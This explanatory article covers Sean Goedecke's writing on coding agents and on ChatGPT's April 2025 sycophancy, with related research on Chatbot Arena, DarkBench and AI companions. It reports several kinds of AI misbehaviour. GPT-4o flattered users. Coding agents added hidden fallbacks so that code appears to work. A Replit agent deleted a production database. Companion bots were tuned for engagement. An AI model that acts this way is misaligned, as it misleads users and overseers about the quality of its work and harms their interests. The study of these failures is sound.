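# Sean Goedecke on sycophancy as the first LLM dark pattern, and his other writing on how language models behave

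## Who is Sean Goedecke, and how does he use language models in his own work?

Sean Goedecke is an Australian software engineer. In April 2025, when ChatGPT users were mocking a fawning update, he argued that flattery was the first "dark pattern" of AI chatbots, meaning a design that leads users to do what they would prefer not to do. He expected the flattery to outlast the update because AI companies have reasons to keep their models praising people.

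Goedecke has a background in philosophy, according to LeadDev, which runs conferences for software engineers. According to Smashing Magazine's *Person Of The Week* (2025), he is based in Melbourne and worked at Zendesk before joining GitHub in 2021; in October 2025 he was a staff engineer there (a rank above senior engineer), working on Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant. He was still writing as a staff engineer in about May 2026, and LeadDev describes him as building AI products at GitHub. His blog is mostly about AI and how large companies work internally. His book, *Software Engineering after the Vibe Shift*, is about how the end of zero interest rates made life harder for software engineers.

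Goedecke is open about his stake in the subject. "I use AI and work at a company building AI tooling," he wrote in a 2025 review of popular arguments against AI. His employer, Microsoft-owned GitHub, gains when programmers adopt tools like Copilot, which is a possible source of bias when he praises them.

### Language models, RLHF and coding agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of writing and code, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it is good at guessing how a passage continues. After this stage, the model can continue a document but is a poor assistant, so its makers train it further.

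Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way of doing that. People compare answers to the same question, their preferences become a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score measures what people rate highly, which overlaps only partly with what is true or useful. For programming, companies also use automatic graders, which run the code a model writes and check the output.

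ChatGPT and Claude are LLMs that people use through a chat window. A coding agent connects the same kind of model to a programmer's files and command line. The programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's agent all work this way. Goedecke looks at the code, so he is not "vibe coding", where people never look at it. Martin Fowler (2026), in *Agentic Programming*, separates vibe coding from this kind of work with agents.

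### What he hands over and what he keeps

In *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer*, published in February 2025, Goedecke described using the models as a very good autocomplete and a patient tutor. His follow-up some fifteen months later, *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer in 2026*, describes a different routine.

| Task | February 2025 | About May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code in areas he knows well | Autocomplete, mostly for boilerplate | An agent drafts every change |
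| Bugs | One attempt, as a last resort | Every bug goes to an agent |
| Finding out how a large codebase works | Himself | Agents |
| Testing | An occasional test script | Agents run the tests, except for user interfaces |
| Messages and design documents | Himself | Himself |
| Learning a subject, proofreading | LLM | LLM |

In 2025, Goedecke's clearest gain from LLMs was in writing throwaway code. He once needed to pull public data from a service, classify it and approximate the classification with simple text-matching rules, all on his own laptop, and he thought LLMs made the work two to four times faster. For production code in Ruby on Rails, his speciality, he trusted himself over the model. When he used a model to make small production changes in a less familiar language, he had an expert check the result.

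By 2026 Goedecke was opening tens of agent sessions a day. He looks at each result for about thirty seconds and usually throws it away, for a reason as simple as "eh, that's not what I was thinking". For a hard task he may reject five or six attempts before he accepts one or writes the change by hand. He reviews the attempts he keeps properly, usually with a single round of edits. Early agents often went wrong and could not recover, so he used to watch them work and step in. Newer agents move too fast for that and mostly fix their own mistakes.

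Debugging is the part of Goedecke's work that has changed most. He estimates that agents correctly diagnose 80% of bugs on their own, but he still considers himself better at it. He gives the example of a bug that took about fourteen agent sessions. Between sessions, he searched logs and Slack messages for clues, reproduced the bug himself and told the agents which theories could not be right. An agent eventually found the cause, but Goedecke credits himself, because he had narrowed the search so far that the problem was much easier by the last session than in the first.

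He does nearly all the writing himself, because he thinks LLMs write too much and miss the central idea of a change. Describing a change in his own words also shows colleagues that he has read the code and isn't asking them to be the first human to do so.

### Where the agents fall short

Most of his complaints concern design. In *If you are good at code review* (September 2025), Goedecke compared agents to enthusiastic junior engineers who never acquire judgement. When he was building an offline version of VicFlora, a reference for identifying plants, Codex put a lot of effort into reverse-engineering the website's code to extract its identification key. He suspected there was an easier way to get the raw data, and found it available for download. On another project, both Codex and Claude Code kept trying to build a whole system for managing background jobs where one ordinary web request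 would do. He caught something like this about once an hour.

From this he concludes that the skill that matters is code review, and in particular thinking about the code that the agent could have written instead. Reviewers who fuss over function names or approve everything will accept designs that should not exist.

Chen and Stratton (2026) offer some outside support in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using the different dates at which firms adopted AI tools to isolate the effect. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully reach finished software because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so review is the scarce resource. The study's main results do not show whether good reviewers get more out of agents than other people do. Some teams have instead responded to better agents by not reading the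 code at all. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the field closely, has described a security company, StrongDM, whose rule is that nobody writes or reads code. He called this "wildly irresponsible", but also worth watching.

In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The natural tool was the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. He says agents given such a job usually add a cruder method in case the first one fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically, so the program runs whether or not the clustering works. He can remove this fallback from production code before submitting the change, but in an experiment, where nobody reads every line, he may measure the fallback and believe he has tested his idea.

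He guesses that reinforcement learning causes this, since code with a fallback is more likely to run successfully and so to score well in training. He has no inside knowledge of that training, but the guess is reasonable. It resembles his account of flattery, in which training rewards something close to what people want and the model learns that instead. A related complaint was still current in July 2026, when a programmer on the blog softwaredoug (2026) recalled mentioning browser storage once and later finding that agents had built so much around this passing mistake that the code had probably tripled in length.

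The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program, meaning their understanding of it, and that the code is a by-product. Critics of AI coding use Naur's argument to say that engineers who delegate never form this theory and that LLMs cannot form one. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke partly agrees, saying that his understanding of a system is less detailed than when he typed every line. But he argues that every engineer's understanding leaves out some layer of the machine, and he constantly uses his own to reject agents' work that does not fit it. He rejects about 80% of what agents give him at a glance, and only about 10% ends up in a change he submits.

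Goedecke thinks agents do build theories of some kind, because their logs show them forming and testing hypotheses about a program, and he doubts that anyone could debug a million lines of code without a theory. But agents cannot keep the theory from one session to the next, and written documentation only partly makes up for the loss. Naur thought that a program whose authors had all left should be rewritten rather than revived. Goedecke finds this a little strong, but agents are newcomers to the program every time they start. He expected the next large advance to come from models that update their own weights as they work, or from sessions long enough to hold weeks of changes.

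The most recent limit Goedecke describes is that agents designing AI systems can overlook what an LLM could do directly. *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems* (Goedecke, 8 November 2026) discusses a man who asked Claude to build a tool that would flag contradictions in a collection of notes. An LLM can do this if someone shows it the notes and asks, but Claude spent weeks on a system to turn sentences into formal logic and compare them mechanically. When the man finally asked why it wasn't working, Claude replied at once that this was a 130-year-old problem with no known solution. Goedecke had seen the same thing while building a flashcard app, where agents kept sorting the cards by keyword when another LLM call would have worked.

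Goedecke suggests that one possible cause is that most of the code in the training data predates LLMs, but he points out that agents don't reach for outdated web libraries, which are also common in that data. Another is that the training environments may give models no access to other models, so they never practise calling one, though he says he doesn't know whether this is true. He prefers the explanation that agents are not very good at software design, and that this is an ordinary example. That would also explain the VicFlora episode.

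### Does any of this make programmers faster?

The best-known test came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its trial covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

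In *METR's AI productivity study is really good* (July 2025), Goedecke praised the trial for using current tools, working professionals and large codebases, whereas much AI research uses old models and toy problems. He did not attribute the result to inexperience, because METR had found that the developers got no faster as the study went on and that those with more practice in Cursor did no better as a group. He found it more convincing that AI has little room to help people who know their code intimately. His own additional hypothesis was that the kind of project mattered, since nearly all were libraries or compilers, where standards are higher than for, say, a start-up's prototype dashboard.

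The false impression of speed interested him more. He suspects that working with AI takes less mental effort, so time seems to pass more quickly. He also sees a benefit that the trial could not capture. When he is too tired to program, he can set an agent to work, and slow progress is better than none. He conceded that his own feeling of going faster might be unreliable. The same caution applies to his 2026 figures, which are also his own impressions of his work.

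METR ran the experiment again from August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Among developers from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. METR (2026) called the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most.

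Later evidence points the same way but doesn't establish the size of the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judged this in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a model-training program using one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it measures progress between models but not how much either one adds to unaided work.

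Newer agents have overcome some of the limits Goedecke described in 2025. That July he was still much faster than Claude at fixing bugs in code he knew well, which was his main reason for believing the slowdown METR reported. Ten months later he was starting every such fix with an agent. His old rules against letting a model write a whole change in familiar code, or research a large codebase, no longer hold either. His complaint about design has held up best, with examples from the plant key in September 2025 to the contradiction-finder in November 2026. The lack of lasting memory is a different sort of problem, because an agent can do excellent work in one session and still start the next with no memory of it.

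### Two habits for handling a model's personality

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live production database. The user, Jason Lemkin, had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, thought this was a mistake for practical reasons. An LLM produces each message by predicting what comes next in the conversation, which includes its own earlier messages, so a model that has called someone "bro" is likely to do so again. Similarly, a transcript full of errors and confessions looks like the work of an incompetent assistant, and the most likely continuation is more mistakes.

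Goedecke recommends correcting the model briefly and matter-of-factly, or starting a new conversation if little would be lost. Better still, where the software allows it, the user can go back to just before the error and reword the request, which removes the error from the conversation. He offers no measurements, and he infers from Lemkin's posts, without having seen the full exchange, that Lemkin had been pressing the agent to confess all along. The mechanism is still plausible, and the advice takes little effort to follow.

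Goedecke's other habit is lying to the model when he wants honest criticism of his writing. In *When you should lie to the language model*, he advises people to say that somebody else wrote the piece. He argues that models are too agreeable, partly because training them to be helpful also tends to train them to please. He also blames companies for tuning them to win on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between answers from two anonymous models. In his experience, asking for harsh feedback does not help much, because the model gives just enough criticism to satisfy the request. So he tells it that he is reviewing the post for another person and that it can be as critical as it needs to be.

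Before he adopted the trick, the model's replies always opened with praise. Afterwards they consisted entirely of detailed criticism. This shows that the tone changed, but not that the criticism became more accurate. He takes only the advice he agrees with and never uses the suggested wording. He checked the post about the trick in a private session, in case the model stored it in memory and recognized the trick the next time. Less than 24 hours after he published the post, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that prompted the complaints about flattery.

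## Why did Goedecke call ChatGPT's flattery a dark pattern, and was it deliberate?

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, mentions a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to limit the damage. On Monday the 28th it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI had published a shorter explanation,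 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025).

Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* came out on the 28th, before either of OpenAI's explanations. When he wrote it, he could draw on the model's behaviour, a public promise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tone it down, and some talk on Twitter. He added notes about OpenAI's explanations and a reply to his critics later, so these should not count as predictions.

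### Training a model to be liked

In the post, Goedecke describes dark patterns as interfaces designed to trick people, such as subscriptions that are easy to start but take a phone call to cancel, and "drip pricing", where the price rises as the customer moves through a purchase. He puts flattery in the same category because constant praise leads people to spend more time talking to the model. He found that the new GPT-4o would put the IQ of anyone who asked at 130 or 135.

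He traced the habit to RLHF. Flattery and rhetorical tricks raise people's ratings just as correct answers do, so the model learns to use them too, even if nobody wants it to flatter.

OpenAI's account of the update is close to his. During training, the company scores answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the weight given to each signal shapes what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

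Giving more weight to being liked can make a model favor flattery. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on being liked, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If being liked counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

Goedecke at first oversimplified by writing as if thumbs-up clicks had always been the reward. In a later note, he took OpenAI's 2 May post to mean that the company had never used them for reinforcement learning before. But OpenAI's first explanation describes teaching models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as ordinary practice. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the clicks had entered training some other way. Users' tastes also shaped the model in another way. In a Wall Street Journal report that the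 Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, people involved in the training said that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Goedecke says that RLHF produced flattery inadvertently, and that companies then began to aim for user-pleasing behaviour to win votes on Chatbot Arena. His *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* explains that votes reward charm because people became bad at judging the content of answers once models passed roughly the level of GPT-4. When he asked the Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed but emphasised different points, and he didn't know which was better. Voters in that position go by length, friendliness and emojis.

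The best example is Meta, which entered a chat-tuned version of its Llama 4 model in the Arena. That version wrote very long answers full of emojis and reached second place. When Meta substituted the ordinary version, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators had already introduced "style control" in 2024, which adjusts scores for length and formatting. Anthropic's models rose in the rankings under it, while OpenAI's and xAI's fell. As Goedecke describes it, though, the adjustment covers headers and lists, so it would not correct for compliments.

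*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader case against the ranking, based on two million Arena contests and 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. This inflates a score even when the versions are equally good, because the highest of 27 noisy measurements will probably be above the true value. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

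LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators estimate that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say the gain disappears as new votes arrive. They note that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an LLM, so a gain on it proves little about human voters. They also say any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that Cohere, where several of the critics work, had recently tested more than OpenAI. They promised to mark a score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

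That dispute is mostly about fairness between companies, and Goedecke's claim doesn't depend on which side is right. Both sides accept that companies try several versions on Arena voters and use the results to choose among them, which LMArena considers a good thing. His claim is weaker for the April update. OpenAI didn't mention the Arena in either of its explanations, and neither the critics nor the operators measured flattery.

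### Memory, and whether people like praise

Goedecke thought the most immediate cause was memory, the feature that carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next. A model with memory could give a frank description of its user's character, and he doubted that people would put up with hearing it. He cited a tweet by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who recalled a plan to let users see the profiles that the software kept of them. People who read that they had "narcissistic tendencies" took such offence that the team hid the profiles. Parakhin said this was the reason for "this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF."

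Goedecke took this as a startling disclosure from an insider, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn’t handle the truth about themselves* also took it to be about ChatGPT. But Willison (2025), quoting the part about the profiles, notes that Parakhin was talking about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which had its own chatbot. The tweet is therefore first-hand evidence of why Microsoft hid its profiles, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's model flattered people. OpenAI said only that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Goedecke's own experiment was also inconclusive. He asked o3, an OpenAI model that had access to memory but supposedly lacked the flattery training, to criticise his personality. Most of its complaints were about how he talked to AI, such as changing the subject abruptly.

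Goedecke's main comparison is with short-video feeds such as TikTok, where someone opens the app to watch one video and leaves an hour later. He asked what a chatbot would be like once its maker had A/B tested and trained its personality to maximise the time people spent talking to it.

Goedecke thought people mocked GPT-4o because it was bad at flattery, at least by the standards of jaded engineers, and that the average user might well enjoy the praise. OpenAI's tests partly support him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users who tried the update before its general release preferred its answers, and that the fury came afterwards from OpenAI's most vocal users. But people may also enjoy flattery for a few days and then tire of it, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The preferences recorded before launch are consistent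 with both accounts.

Flattery may lead people to do things they would prefer not to do, even if they enjoy it. Someone can enjoy every clip in a video feed and still regret the hour spent watching. Similarly, a writer may love hearing that a draft is brilliant but not want to publish a bad one, which is why Goedecke disowns his drafts before asking for criticism. On this reading, a dark pattern works against what people want on reflection, which thumbs-up clicks don't measure.

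### Can a dark pattern be an accident?

Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, objected that a dark pattern has to be intentional. They said the flattery had emerged from training and nobody at the AI companies had designed it. Goedecke answered that dark patterns can be accidental. If the unsubscribe button on his app AutoDeck stopped working, the customer wouldn't care whether he had broken it on purpose.

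That is true for the customer, but it changes his definition, which began with interfaces *designed* to trick people. His example is more useful if we consider what the company does after the button breaks. At first, the broken button is a bug. If the company then notices that fewer people are cancelling and decides to leave it broken, it becomes intentional. So whether ChatGPT's flattery was deliberate depends largely on what OpenAI knew when it released the model and what it did next.

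Goedecke also made the bolder claim that the flattery was "largely deliberate, in service of maximizing benchmarks and user retention". The evidence is very different depending on whether this means that OpenAI trained the model to keep people talking, that it chose a version because people kept coming back, or that it wanted the model to flatter.

### What OpenAI knew and chose

None of the published accounts shows OpenAI training the model on engagement. Thumbs-up clicks and choices between two answers record whether somebody liked an answer, not how long they stayed or whether they returned the next day. Training for approval may well lengthen conversations as a side effect, but Goedecke had imagined time spent as the direct goal of training.

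There is good evidence that OpenAI chose the April update partly by engagement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidates and A/B tested the handful that did best on intelligence and safety with some users. The standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, treated the rate of daily or weekly return as an important measure. OpenAI also says that "positive signals from the users who tried out the model" decided the launch. It lists usage patterns among what its A/B tests measure, but doesn't single out daily return.

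OpenAI also went ahead despite a warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's version is milder. It says that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that the company had no dedicated test for it before launch. (Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.)

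The newspaper reported that OpenAI's staff had identified the problem before the release, whereas the company said they had only a vague unease. The newspaper's sources are anonymous employees, but there are several of them, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the warning sound vague. Even by its own account, the company used the numbers to overrule the people whose job was to notice such problems, a decision it called "the wrong call".

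There is little evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users. The closest is a leaked system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the rollback, and that the earlier set included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Willison chose to believe that removing this line was part of the fix, but noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Even so, matching a user's tone is different from flattering them. OpenAI had also written in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, that the assistant was there to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. The objections from OpenAI's own staff and the speed of the withdrawal make it likely that the company meant this.

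OpenAI's next step is harder to excuse as an accident. It restored a version from late March, known as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The Wall Street Journal report also says that the restored model remained sycophantic. By this point OpenAI knew about the problem, but its reported reason for leaving it in place was to keep those gains, not that flattery brought users back.

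"Largely deliberate" therefore overstates OpenAI's intent in the April update. OpenAI trained a model to be liked, picked the version that people returned to, and released it despite its own experts' doubts. It knowingly took a risk, but it did not set out to build a flatterer. The update is still a dark pattern if keeping an accidental behavior that turns out to be profitable counts as one.

### Was it the first?

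In March 2025, a month before Goedecke's post, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues listed sycophancy among six dark patterns in chatbots in their paper *DarkBench*. They wrote prompts by hand that were meant to draw out each behaviour and had LLMs produce more in the same style, for a total of 660. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged whether each answer showed the dark pattern its prompt targeted.

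| Dark pattern | What it means in DarkBench | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewording it | 79% | 52% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship, or ingratiation | 77% | 84% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or advice for crimes | 55% | 80% |
| Anthropomorphization | Passing as a person | 35% | 33% |
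| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 63% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's opinions dishonestly | 13% | 16% |

Sycophancy was the rarest of the six patterns, but that may not count much against Goedecke's choice of it. The prompts were adversarial, so the percentages don't show how often each pattern occurs in everyday use, and the GPT-4o in the study predates the April update. Kran and colleagues also define sycophancy more narrowly than Goedecke does. Their example is a chatbot that feeds climate scepticism to someone who mentions reading sceptical articles. Telling users they are brilliant fits better under user retention, which includes ingratiation and on which GPT-4o scored 84%.

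"First" holds up better as a remark about which dark pattern the public noticed first. It is wrong if it means that nobody had identified another dark pattern in chatbots or applied the label to this one, and a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" even earlier, in 2021. Esben Kran, DarkBench's lead author, told VentureBeat that the GPT-4o episode was an early warning. According to the article, developers chasing profit and engagement may "introduce or tolerate" such behaviour, and "tolerate" better describes what OpenAI did. In a later note to his post, Goedecke named another dark pattern, GPT-5's habit of ending an answer with a teaser for something else it could do, though he found it less dark than flattery.

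Goedecke and DarkBench mean different things by "sycophancy", which is typical of the research. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that they used the word for quite different behaviours. The review separates responses to a user's beliefs from responses to the user as a person, and open forms from subtle ones. Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with models openly giving way to a factual error, while only 12 covered open praise of a user's abilities or work, which is what GPT-4o was mocked for. Scores depend heavily on which behaviour a benchmark measures. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which checks whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which looks at how models validate people who ask for personal advice.

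AI companies have to choose a definition of sycophancy too. In a 2026 study that Willison quotes, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

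Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts readily recognised flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but they were divided over whether it is also sycophantic for a model to soften or omit criticism out of deference.

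## What does he fear from AI companions, memory and subtler flattery?

In his April 2025 post, Goedecke also worried about what happens after the flattery works. Suppose ChatGPT convinces him that a blog post is groundbreaking, and he publishes it to silence or criticism. Or suppose he leaves a partner who doesn't understand him the way the model seems to. He would then be unhappy and tempted to go back to the model for comfort, sinking deeper into the illusion.

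He compares this to a trick that door-to-door evangelists use on new converts. They send the converts out to knock on doors, knowing that many people will be rude, and the rudeness drives the converts back to the church. He thought a model might even deliberately set users up to fail so that they spend more time chatting.

The basic cycle requires only that a model flatter users more than the world does. The deliberate version is harder to produce because training would have to connect bad advice with a long, unhappy conversation days later, which ratings of single answers can't do. But a company that chooses between model versions by how often users return could end up with such a model by accident. OpenAI used return rates this way when it chose the April update.

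Goedecke thought Character.AI, a site where people create and share chatbots, might show how this would develop. He wrote that its heaviest users spent more than ten hours a day role-playing with bots such as "your loving husband and child", though he gave no source for the figure. He expected video calls with an "algorithmically perfect person" to be even harder to stop using.

Chai Research, a smaller company that runs a companion app, had already tried training for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a second model to predict which replies would keep a user talking, had the chatbot draft several replies each time, and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The chatbot was GPT-J, a weak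 model even then.

### The case for regulating products

Goedecke returned to the subject a few months later, in *The case for regulating AI companions* (2025). He accepted that AI models are "grown, not designed", so companies often get behaviour that nobody planned. But he had become less willing to call such behaviour a simple mistake, and he asked what a company would do when a dangerous accident was also very profitable.

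His main example was the difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o was the free default, which most people used. Programmers and AI enthusiasts were the main users of o3, the stronger model. Even after OpenAI toned GPT-4o down, it was still much more flattering than o3, and Goedecke attributed this to their different audiences. Professionals want a research or coding assistant, and flattery would make o3 worse at that job. Newcomers and people who want to chat are more likely to enjoy being flattered. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to keep GPT-4o flattering, as long as the public didn't object too loudly.

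This is plausible, but the difference between the models could have another cause. OpenAI trained o3 heavily on problems with checkable answers, where charm isn't rewarded, so it may have become less flattering regardless of who used it. OpenAI's reported reason for restoring an earlier sycophantic GPT-4o was also unrelated to its users' tastes.

Goedecke was also wrong about Google. He wrote that Google and Anthropic didn't share OpenAI's problem because their users were mainly developers. He made an exception for Google's AI search summaries, which he said aren't really a chat. But Google had announced in May 2025 that its Gemini chat app had more than 400 million monthly users.

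Goedecke thought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was worse than OpenAI, because OpenAI's incentives were pushing it towards flattery while xAI was pursuing it deliberately. xAI had just added "companions" to its chatbot, Grok. The default female one was a sexualised anime girl, and the company advertised for a "Fullstack Engineer — Waifus" (a waifu is an anime character whom a fan treats as a wife or girlfriend). Goedecke had assumed that large AI companies would consider this unacceptable and leave it to small ones. In his view, social disapproval had been the only barrier, and xAI was breaking it down. He thought it much more dangerous for a large company to do this, because it can afford to train its models on user behaviour at scale.

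Meta had already let people create and talk to AI characters since 2024, which Goedecke's post doesn't mention. The Chai experiment also shows that a small company can optimise for engagement, although a large one can do so with a far better model and many more users.

Goedecke therefore argues for regulation. He compares companies to AI models because a company can do things that none of the people in it would do alone. A company that optimises for revenue and engagement will drift towards products that ensnare people emotionally, and one that holds back will lose customers to competitors that don't. Governments already use building codes and bans on poisonous chemicals in products to deal with this kind of competition. He wants them to regulate AI products for the same reason, to stop companies renting "mass-produced waifus" to lonely and vulnerable people, but he does not say what the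 rules should be.

### What companies and lawmakers did next

Goedecke guessed that if Grok's companions made money, OpenAI would compete with xAI for the market. He would have been surprised to see Anthropic or Google enter it, because Anthropic has a strong safety culture and Google avoids risk. This fits badly with his claim that a large AI company "simply can't avoid going down this path", because if culture and caution can keep two large companies out, the incentives are strong but can be resisted.

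OpenAI did move in the direction he expected. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, and that it would act like a friend for users who wanted that, though "not because we are usage-maxxing". OpenAI then postponed the erotica. Its plan didn't go as far as xAI's, since it loosened the rules for a general assistant, whereas xAI had built an AI girlfriend. Google had come closer to the market than Goedecke allowed. In August 2024, it licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired the site's founders.

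New York and California now regulate AI companions too. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks, and to take steps to keep sexual material from them. Under the California law, people harmed by a violation can sue.

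Neither law does much about the incentive Goedecke describes, because a company can give every required reminder and still train its model to maximise time spent talking. An earlier draft of the California bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed this restriction. China's internet regulator went further in its draft rules of December 2025, which would forbid companies from designing products with the goal of making users dependent or replacing human contact. This is closer to what Goedecke's argument calls for, though a regulator may find it hard to prove a company's goal.

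### Does flattery harm people?

The best evidence for the first half of Goedecke's cycle is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more neutral one. Those who got the flattering model came away more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

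The researchers assigned the models at random, so the flattery caused these differences. This supports two steps of the cycle, that flattery can make a person handle a conflict worse and that it can make the flattering model more attractive. The experiments don't show whether people go back to the model because the conflict then went badly, the step that would make the cycle reinforce itself.

Longer studies have linked chatbot use to loneliness, but it is harder to say what causes what. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The researchers also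 randomised the topic of conversation. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot.

Companions can also help lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The effect recurred each day for a week. A week is too short to detect the dependence that Goedecke fears, but a rule that made companions useless would deprive lonely people of this relief.

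The worst outcomes affect a small share of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show how many of these people would have been ill without ChatGPT.

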